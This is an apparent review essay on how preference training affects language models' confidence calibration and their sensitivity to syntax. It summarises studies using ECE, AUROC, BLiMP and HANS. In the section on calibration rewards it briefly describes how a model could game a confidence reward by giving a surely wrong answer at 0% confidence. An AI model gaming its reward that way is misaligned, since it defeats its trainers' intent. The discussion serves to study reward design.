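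Repairs help to distinguish these cases because they add different amounts of information. Temperature scaling adjusts confidence using a single number for a whole set of questions. That number contains no information about any particular question, so if confidence is good at separating correct answers from errors after the repair, it must have been good at this before. Retraining on labelled answers can teach the model which kinds of question it gets wrong, so if confidence separates them better afterwards, the model may have learned this from the retraining.

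A fall in ECE alone doesn't show that a model's confidence is useful for spotting errors, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. Both ECE and AUROC are needed to distinguish poor calibration from a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Finished models still rank their answers

Across the five post-trained models in *Know When You're Wrong*, average AUROC over the seven tasks ranged from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.81 for Qwen3 30B, while average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Even the worst-calibrated model therefore gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one in about three quarters of random pairs. The paper has no figures for the base versions, so post-training may still have reduced these models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

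Supervised fine-tuning then cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers trained the model on correct answers that it had written itself. Training on the original GSM8K solutions reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The model already had most of its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have recovered the rest or taught it, since the training covered the same seven tasks as the test.

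The copies trained with GRPO and DPO also had a lower ECE (0.135 and 0.117) than the starting model, although the abstract says both methods degraded confidence reliability. Most of this drop came from higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, and both methods left most of its existing miscalibration in place.

The same paper tested how a distorted confidence scale affects retrieval. The model answered TriviaQA questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few confidences lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. Yet the original confidences were almost as useful for choosing which questions needed a lookup. Lookups on 21.5%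 of questions improved accuracy by 7.9 points before fine-tuning, and lookups on 19.4% improved it by 8.3 points afterwards.

### Where a single temperature fails

Researchers fit a temperature on questions with known answers, choosing the value that gives the right answers the lowest log loss. Kadavath and colleagues found that one temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggested that RLHF had distorted confidence in much the same way everywhere. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the distortion was less uniform in four newer models. Three had been trained with DPO, and the researchers describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model.

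They fitted each temperature on Alpaca, the set of instructions and free-form replies, and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions. They also fitted temperatures on exam questions, and compared both approaches with their own method, CALM, which retrains the model. The table gives ECE on exam questions, and the last column uses a different sample of those questions.

| Model | No repair | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca | Temperature from exam questions |
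|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca worsened calibration in two of the four models. A temperature fitted on the right kind of question worked on the same weights, so this failure doesn't show that the models had lost their information about uncertainty. It suggests that the size of the distortion depends on the kind of question, as it would if the reward had favoured some kinds of answer more than others. The test is also hard, because Alpaca and the exam differ in answer format as well as subject. Without AUROC figures, we can't tell from the low ECEs in the last column how well confidence distinguished correct answers from errors.

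CALM is a bilevel method, which means it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, except that every token in the vocabulary has its own temperature and offset. The outer problem is to choose the temperatures and offsets that maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs. Maximising entropy needs no labels, but it always favours less confidence, and only the fine-tuning objective limits this effect.

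CALM lowered ECE on all four models and beat the temperature fitted on Alpaca on three, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the researchers trained CALM on exam questions instead, its ECE was 0.175 for Llama and 0.253 for Mistral, far worse than with ordinary temperature scaling. Because CALM changes the weights and can reduce accuracy this much, its results are poor evidence about what the original model contained.

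Jin and colleagues also measured agreement among sampled answers on TriviaQA and found an ECE of 0.074 for the unrepaired Mistral model, compared with 0.335 for its answer letters on the exam. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that a model's letter probabilities can be badly distorted while the spread of its free-form answers remains a fair guide to accuracy. CALM, trained this time on another trivia set, lowered the four models' average ECE on TriviaQA from 0.085 to 0.067.

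### Choosing the temperature with the base model

If the base model is well calibrated, it can replace labelled answers. DACA, an earlier method, sets the temperature to bring the tuned model's answer probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, explain that DACA uses only questions on which the two models give the same answer.

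To see why, suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 60% while the tuned model gives B 90%. No temperature can change the tuned model's choice, so the closest it can get to the base model is 50% for each option, at an infinite temperature. Including questions like this would raise the fitted temperature and leave the tuned model underconfident, even if B is right. But questions on which the models agree are probably easier than average, so a temperature fitted only to them may be too low for the rest.

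Luo and colleagues' method, Dual-Align, brings back the questions on which the two models disagree. It converts each model's internal state at every layer into probabilities for the answer options, then compares these probabilities between the models. They stay close at every layer when the models agree on an answer, but separate abruptly at one layer when the models disagree. From that layer on, Dual-Align measures how evenly the score of the chosen answer is spread over the layers, and looks for a temperature that brings this measure close to the base model's. The more abrupt the separation on a question, the more weight Dual-Align gives this criterion relative to matching the final probabilities.

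The table gives ECE on MMLU.

| Model | No repair | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align worked less well on other sizes of Qwen2.5, lowering ECE from 0.207 to 0.094 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.113 to 0.092 at 32 billion. When the researchers matched final probabilities on every question, including those where the models disagreed, Llama's ECE was still 0.103, which supports leaving such questions out, as DACA does. Finding the exact layer matters less than the paper claims. Starting three quarters of the way through the network on every question gave an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.024 for the full method in the same test, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.005 between runs.

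In both methods, the base model is used only to set the temperature. The tuned model then works alone, so any difference in confidence between questions comes from the tuned model. Luo and colleagues see the split between layers as a root cause of miscalibration, but the success of Dual-Align is weak evidence for this, because a temperature fitted to labelled answers did as well or better without any information about the layers.

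### Adding confidence to a reward for correctness

Changing the training objective could prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Most attempts so far belong to RLVR and use no human preferences. Damani and colleagues proposed one of the simplest in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer, and the reward is

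$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer is right with probability $a$, the expected reward is

$$a - a(1-q)^2 - (1-a)q^2 = a^2 - (q-a)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest at $q=a$, so stating the true probability is still the best choice, as it is under a Brier reward alone. At $q=a$ the expected reward is $a^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

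RLCR trains stated confidence, whereas Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied answer probabilities in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They found the clearest sign that training can damage discrimination itself. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For each test problem, they sampled several answers and calculated how often a right answer had a higher average log-probability per token than a wrong answer to the same problem. This measure, the AUROC, fell steadily as accuracy rose during training.

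They attribute the worse calibration to what GRPO optimises. For a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, let $t$ be the right answer's average log-probability minus the wrong one's. Apart from its limits on the size of each update, GRPO follows the gradient that raises the average of $t$, whereas AUROC depends only on how often $t$ is positive. Suppose training changes $t$ from 1 to 3 for one pair and from 0.1 to −0.5 for another. The average rises from 0.55 to 1.25, but $t$ is now positive for only one pair. The paper says that this mismatch makes worse calibration inevitable, but its proof shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee better discrimination. The evidence for an actual decline comes from the training curves.

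The remedy, calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), minimises $\log(1+\exp(-t/\tau))$ instead. With this loss, pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence on training. When $\tau$ is 0.5, the setting for the larger model, a pair with a gap of −0.5 has about 40 times as much influence as a pair with a gap of 2. CAPO also excludes right answers to which the base model gives a very low probability, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it gives a very high probability, which may contain only a small error.

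On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.78 after CAPO and 0.63 after GRPO, and the larger model's was 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO. Accuracy was similar or better with CAPO. Because these figures compare two training methods, the difference doesn't measure how much information GRPO destroyed. When Wang and colleagues used confidence to select among sampled answers to AIME 2024 and 2025, the larger model answered 38.3% correctly with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of about three problems out of 60.

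Temperature scaling is unlikely to repair a ranking like GRPO's, but the model may still hold information elsewhere about which answers are right. The AUROC for that ranking compares answers to the same problem, so a model could score badly on it while still being less confident on hard problems than on easy ones. *Know When You're Wrong* asked Qwen3-4B whether its own answers to GSM8K problems were right and measured the probability of "yes". The AUROC of this probability was 0.773 before further GRPO training and 0.799 after.

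Part of the argument applies to RLHF. GRPO has the same linear form when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, but it widens the gap between preferred and less preferred answers, so its effect on discrimination depends on how closely preference follows correctness. The diagnosis doesn't apply to DPO, whose loss already has a logistic form like CAPO's. However, that form doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO reduced the GSM8K figure from 0.773 to 0.629 but raised the corresponding TriviaQA figure from 0.829 to 0.851.

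### Preference pairs that teach confidence

Long answers make a Brier reward harder to use, because one answer can contain many claims of varying certainty. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to break its answers into separate claims, each with a stated confidence, and checked the claims against retrieved evidence. They then tried GRPO with a reward for both correctness and a low Brier score on every claim. After this training, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9, though only 82–84% of the claims were correct.

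Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as more claims become correct, the penalty for stating high confidence in every claim shrinks. If 84% of claims are correct, stating 95% confidence in every claim instead of 84% lowers the score by only about 0.012 per claim. Second, GRPO compares whole answers, and an answer's reward depends much more on which claims it contains than on how well the confidences fit them. Neither problem necessarily arises in RLCR's original setting, where each answer is short and has a single confidence.

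Their own method, CURE, uses DPO to calibrate confidence. A larger model edits an answer to lower the confidence of its wrong claims and raise that of its correct ones, and the edited version becomes the preferred answer. Both versions make the same claims and differ only in confidence and the reasoning behind it. PPO-M uses a similar idea. A final GRPO stage rewards correct claims but leaves out the tokens that express confidence. The table shows results on FactBench, a set of requests for factual information.

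| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any calibration stage | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint GRPO reward, best version | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| DPO on confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then GRPO on correctness | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

DPO improved discrimination but not ECE. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC and conclude that the joint reward failed, but it had the best Brier score of the four. On a set of biographies, the full method raised accuracy from the original model's 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The ECE comparison mixes two kinds of confidence, because the original model's ECE comes from token probabilities.

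The preference pairs relied on outside fact-checking, so the gain in AUROC may come from new information about which claims tend to be wrong. The result also matters for RLHF because it came from DPO, an ordinary preference method. Stated confidence became a better guide to errors because the pairs rewarded exactly that. Human raters could supply such pairs only if they knew which claims were right.

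Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) uses no outside information. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each prompt and ranked them by the model's confidence. They measured confidence as the average probability gap between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer. They then trained a reward model to prefer the more confident answers and ran PPO.

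| Model and task | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% → 58.6% | 0.429 → 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% → 78.1% | 0.208 → 0.184 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% → 88.1% | 0.122 → 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% → 98.8% | 0.074 → 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% → 97.0% | 0.161 → 0.051 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% → 61.1% | 0.251 → 0.196 |

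The gains in accuracy suggest that confidence still carried information about correctness, since the reward had no other source of that information. The gains in calibration are weaker evidence that overconfidence fell. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma was wrong only 3% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.161. The rest was underconfidence, which a reward for confidence would reduce. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose. Replacing PPO with DPO raised ECE on both tasks, to 0.188 on ARC Easy and 0.309 on CommonsenseQA.

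van Niekerk and colleagues also ran PPO on the Qwen and Gemma models with a reward model trained on human preferences. ECE rose and accuracy fell in all four mathematics comparisons. For Gemma on MultiArith, ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.127 while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so lost ability can't explain the increase there.

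## What syntactic sensitivity means and how it is tested

The second effect that researchers attribute to preference training is that a model may come to rely more on meaning and less on syntax when it processes sentences. Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences, and semantics is what words and sentences mean. The two overlap because syntax helps determine meaning. For example, "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" differ only in word order, which determines who got the money.

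A model can often interpret a sentence correctly without using its syntax. For example, a model that knows that students read books will correctly say who did the reading in "The book was read by the student", even if it ignores word order. The same model would have to guess who paid whom in "The judge was paid by the actor", because either person could plausibly pay the other. If meaning does displace syntax after preference training, the model must be relying more on associations between words, like the one between students and books, because nobody can work out the meaning of the second sentence without its structure.

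"Sensitivity to syntax" can refer to at least four things. A model may give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, follow rules based on structure instead of word position, or represent structure in its internal states. It may also react to the form of a sentence when only the meaning should count, and less sensitivity of this kind would be better.

Syntactic sensitivity is separate from the variety of structures in a model's own writing. A model could begin every reply with the same construction and still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical versions of hundreds of others.

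### Preferring grammatical sentences

The usual test of grammatical preference is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in a detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, generated from templates, in 12 categories of English grammar. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability than the other, without having to answer a question. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

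The two sentences in each pair have nearly the same words and the same length, which removes most of the other influences on a sentence's probability. The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddity affects both sentences in the pair. When people judged a sample of pairs, individuals chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority of twenty people chose it 96.4% of the time.

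A correct preference doesn't prove that the model has a grammatical rule. In "The cats annoy Tim", the subject comes right before the verb, so a model can choose the right verb form just by knowing which words tend to follow each other. Warstadt and colleagues also tested a model that predicts each word from only the four before it. It scored 61% overall, and 80% on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken".

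The overall score also measures semantics as well as syntax. One category contrasts "No boy knew fewer than six guys" with "No boy knew at most six guys", which is unacceptable because of the quantifier's meaning. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers and found median accuracies above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for six categories closer to meaning, including quantifiers. Many of the models are old, and BERT, from 2018, and its variants supply over half of all the results in their review. A loss confined to syntax could therefore go unnoticed in the overall score, and a drop in that score could come from semantics.

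BLiMP accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the grammatical sentence. If further training cut the odds in favour of every grammatical sentence from 100:1 to 2:1, the score would stay the same.

### Following structure instead of word position

Tests of structural generalisation are harder to pass without sensitivity to syntax, because a simpler rule gives the wrong answer on the test sentences. Mueller and colleagues had models turn statements into questions. To turn "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into a question, the model has to move "have" to the front. Two rules would produce this result: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence.

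The rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The structural rule moves "haven't" and produces a proper question. The positional rule moves "have", which belongs to the clause about the newt, and produces an ungrammatical sentence. A model that always follows the positional rule will therefore get 100% on sentences where the rules agree and 0% on sentences like this one. Both kinds need to be tested because a model that fails on both may not be doing the task at all.

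A model that succeeds on familiar kinds of examples but fails on new ones may still represent their syntactic structure correctly. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't show whether a model lacks this information or has it but relies on superficial features anyway.

### HANS and the shared-word shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the same idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by treating a sentence as implying anything made from its own words, but it would then wrongly classify "The actor was paid by the judge" as implying "The actor paid the judge".

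Their test set, HANS, targets three such shortcuts. In each example below, the arrow points from the first sentence to the one the model has to judge.

| The shortcut assumes that a sentence implies | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
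| any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

For each shortcut, HANS has 5,000 items where the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly be the subject or the object, so a model can't rely on associations like the one between students and books.

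They tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard inference dataset with 392,702 training examples. Only 261 of these contradict the shared-word shortcut, compared with 2,158 that support it. All four models did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the first sentence implied the second, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't. People recruited online found HANS hard too, but their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of item, at 75% and 77%.

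An overall score would hide this pattern. A model that always answers "implied" gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing. Scores of 100% and 50% have the same average as 75% and 75%, but only the first pair suggests a shortcut. Researchers therefore have to report the two halves separately.

Even then, a lopsided result has more than one possible cause. In every HANS item, the second sentence uses only words from the first, so a model with a general habit of answering "implied" would look the same as one that relies on the shortcut. The good MNLI scores rule out such a habit for McCoy and colleagues' models, but researchers who prompt a chat model need a similar check. On the items with "if", a model that answers wrongly may have identified the clause correctly but misjudged what "if" does to it, which would be an error about the meaning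 of a word.

HANS also shows that a model can have information about structure and not use it. BERT, one of the four models, got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But earlier work had found that the same pretrained model was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to MNLI, which provided little training signal for using structure. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. Some of this improvement was probably specific to particular templates, since BERT still failed on certain types of sentence that the researchers had held back from training.

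Training can therefore change how much a model uses syntactic structure without necessarily changing the syntactic information it encodes. The same could be true of preference training, so a poor HANS score after RLHF would not by itself show that the model had lost any of that information.

### Structure inside the model

Researchers can look directly at a model's internal states to find out what it represents. For each word, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from these lists.

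A structural probe looks for the sentence's tree, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "keys" is one link away from "rattle". "Cabinet" stands right beside "rattle" but is two links away, because it depends on "keys". If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them, training looks for a matrix $B$ such that

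$$d_{ij} \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

for as many pairs of words as possible. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that one can recover from these estimated distances.

Graichen and colleagues report that 85% of 147 studies recovered syntactic information with such probes. But a model may not use the information that a probe recovers.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with higher probe scores also score higher on BLiMP. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no statistically significant relationship between probe scores and overall BLiMP accuracy. For the structural probe, a 10-point increase in probe accuracy was associated with an increase of about 1.3 points on BLiMP ($p=0.12$). A sample of 32 models can't rule out a modest link, but the result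 shows that a probe score is a poor substitute for a grammar test.

Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy in only one individual category, agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. The researchers doubt that this relationship is real, because a control probe trained only to recover similarities in word meaning also predicted accuracy in one category. They then looked at single links that should matter for a particular pair, such as the link between subject and verb in a test of agreement. The probe's success or failure at finding the link matched the model's success or failure on the pair only 40–60% of the time.

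Intervening in a model gives better evidence that it uses syntactic information. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven open models. For each BLiMP set, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units (single positions in the hidden states) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on the other half by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model, so the units this method finds matter much more in some models than in others. Graichen and colleagues report that 19% of studies use interventions.

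### Reacting to form when only meaning should count

A model should give the same answer whether a question is in the active or passive voice. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions in two ways and gave them to 23 models. One version changed the sentence structure but kept the words, for example by moving "Abraham Maslow" from the start of a sentence to the end. The other kept the structure and replaced words with synonyms. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.6 points with the new structures and by 7.7 points with the synonyms.

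Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on structure. The gap probably overstates this, because some of the synonyms change the question. In one example, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of Maslow's theory. Looser paraphrases are even harder to interpret because they change words and structure together. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions in this way lowered two models' scores by 6 to 10 points.

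A small drop after a change of structure isn't always a good sign. A model that ignored word order completely would be unaffected by a change from active to passive, but it would fail HANS. A model should change its answer when a new structure changes the meaning, and only then, so researchers need both kinds of test.

A model can also wrongly link sentence patterns to subjects. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense. To study this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts, with each type of fact always written in its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual pattern, 93% when antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompt, and 40% when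 the prompt used a pattern from another type of fact.

Replacing words with synonyms within the usual pattern left accuracy at 93%, so unfamiliar words alone don't explain the fall to 40%. But the model gave the expected answer to only 13% of nonsense prompts like the one about Paris. The training data also tied patterns to facts far more rigidly than ordinary text does, so the experiment is better evidence that models can learn this fault than of how common it is.

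### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers who can't compare a model's probabilities for two sentences can instead ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection, using three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models.

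The direct method compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The prompting method asks the model about each sentence alone, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer, or shows it both and asks which is better. The direct method nearly always gave higher accuracy. Models that scored above chance scored higher when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one. The more a prompt differed from plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with those of the direct method.

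One way this can happen resembles overconfidence. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% for the grammatical sentence and 80% for the ungrammatical one. It answers "Yes" to both, so it scores no better than chance, although its probabilities differ in the right direction.

Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They conclude that a model's failure to answer questions about grammar doesn't prove it lacks that knowledge. Their evidence is limited because they tried only three prompt formats, gave no worked examples, and tested no chat models.

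The difference between the methods matters especially when comparing a base model with its tuned version. Tuning teaches a model to answer questions, so the tuned version could do better when asked about grammar even if its grammatical preferences hadn't changed. It could also do worse if it had become more inclined to say "Yes". Comparing sentence probabilities avoids both problems, but it can't show whether the model uses its grammatical knowledge when answering questions.

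## The GPT-3.5 experiment behind the claim that meaning displaces syntax

The conjecture that RLHF makes a model rely less on syntax comes from one paragraph in the discussion of a paper by Mueller and colleagues, published in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paper is about in-context learning, in which a model learns from worked examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The researchers tested whether ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families picked up a rule about sentence structure or a cruder rule that gives the same answers on the examples. Their main finding was that models trained on a lot of source code generalised better.

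### Eight examples that fit two rules

One task was question formation, with sentences like the one about the zebras and the newt. The prompt contained eight statements, each paired with its question form, then a new statement for the model to turn into a question. All eight examples fit both the structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary verb) and the positional rule (move the first auxiliary in the sentence).

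In the other task, tense reinflection, the model had to put a past-tense sentence into the present. "Confused" has the same form with singular and plural subjects, but the present tense requires a choice between "confuses" and "confuse", so the model has to identify which noun the verb agrees with. In one example, "Her newt around your unicorn confused some quail", the verb becomes "confuses" whether it agrees with its subject, "newt", or with "unicorn", the noun just before it.

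The test sentences separate the two rules. "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras" should become "The yak upon my ravens entertains her zebras", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest preceding noun, "ravens", will write "entertain". Each task had 100 sentences like this, where only the structural rule works, and 100 familiar ones where both rules work.

Mueller and colleagues counted a question as correct if its first word was the right auxiliary, whatever came after it. For tense reinflection, they required every verb to be in the right form and the right place. They ran the OpenAI and PaLM models at temperature 0.

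A program generated all the sentences from a small grammar. The meanings of the words give the model almost no help, because a newt can confuse a quail about as easily as a quail can confuse a newt. The tasks are therefore good tests of syntax, but they can't show whether a model that does badly has started to rely more on meaning.

### Familiar sentences and new structures

The conjecture is based on three versions of GPT-3.5. According to Mueller and colleagues, code-davinci-002 had only been pretrained, on text and a large amount of code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from it by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. Text-davinci-003 had similar pretraining, followed by RLHF.

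On familiar sentences, text-davinci-003 did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models, but it did consistently worse than text-davinci-002 on sentences where the rules give different answers. Mueller and colleagues plotted these accuracies but did not tabulate them, so the exact size of the gap is unpublished.

Code-davinci-002 generalised better than every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model, including text-davinci-002. If all three versions started from equivalent pretraining, supervised fine-tuning made generalisation worse, and RLHF made it worse still.

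One version of the prompt gives more direct evidence of whether text-davinci-003 analysed the sentences correctly. It required the model to write a few lines of code before answering, storing parts of the sentence in variables with names such as "main_subject". On question formation, text-davinci-003 filled in these variables less accurately than text-davinci-002. Across the models, accuracy in filling in the variables had a rank correlation of 0.71 with accuracy on new structures.

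However, this prompt tests more than syntax. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the variable names with made-up words such as "wug", code-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 97% to 76%, while GPT-4's fell only from 97% to 96%. So at least one model's high score depended partly on familiar names. Text-davinci-003 might have become worse at using such names, or at working with code, without becoming less sensitive to syntax in ordinary sentences.

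The mistakes don't suggest that meaning had displaced syntax. When the models got question formation wrong, all of them usually did so by moving whichever auxiliary wasn't negated. They would correctly begin the question with "Has" for "The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak", but they would also use "Has" for "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak", where the question should begin with "Hasn't". The eight examples give no reason to do this, since half of their verbs are negative. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models favour affirmative forms because these are more common, particularly at the start of a question.

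In tense reinflection, every model followed the structural rule more often than not, and most mistakes came from making the verb agree with the nearest noun. In the other task, when the models failed to use structure, they mostly relied on word frequency.

### HANS scores for the two models

Mueller and colleagues also tested the models on HANS, the inference items designed to detect shortcuts based on shared words. They put eight MNLI examples in the prompt, then asked whether the second sentence of each new pair was "definitely true", to be answered "Yes" or "No". They used 300 HANS items whose correct answer was "Yes" and 300 whose correct answer was "No".

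The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. The last two columns can be calculated from the others, assuming that every reply was "Yes" or "No".

| Model | Accuracy when implied | Accuracy when not implied | Average | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92% | 81% | 86.5% | 55.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% | 91% | 81.5% | 40.5% |
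| text-davinci-003 | 97% | 70% | 83.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 68% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 69.5% | 80.5% |

Text-davinci-003's average accuracy was only two points higher than text-davinci-002's, but it was 25 points higher when the first sentence implied the second and 21 points lower when it didn't. This is what one would expect if text-davinci-003 relied more on the shortcuts that HANS targets. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the pattern, because with 300 items in each half, the standard error of the 21-point difference is about 3 points.

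But a model that simply says "Yes" more often would show the same pattern. The scores for each shortcut help to show what changed.

| Shortcut | text-davinci-002: implied / not implied | text-davinci-003: implied / not implied |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from the same words | 84% / 98% | 96% / 99% |
| Any unbroken run of the words | 67% / 86% | 100% / 50% |
| Any complete clause or phrase | 64% / 88% | 96% / 61% |

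The first row includes pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model has to keep track of who did what to whom to get both halves of this row right. Text-davinci-003 scored almost perfectly on both, and better than text-davinci-002. A general loss of sensitivity to syntax should have lowered these scores.

In the second row, text-davinci-003 answered "Yes" 33 points more often when that was right and 36 points more often when it was wrong. In the third row, the increases were 32 and 27 points. It had therefore become much more likely to answer "Yes" to these items, but hardly any better or worse at distinguishing those where "Yes" was right from those where it was wrong. This could be caused by greater reliance on the shortcuts or by a greater tendency to call something "definitely true" when unsure. Testing the same models on pairs that share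 few words would help to separate these explanations.

Text-davinci-002 may be the more unusual of the two models. On items where the first sentence didn't imply the second, it was 10 points more accurate than code-davinci-002, while text-davinci-003 was 11 points less accurate. Nearly half of the 21-point gap therefore comes from text-davinci-002's higher score. Text-davinci-003 still beat Llama 2 and PaLM on these items, although both of those are base models.

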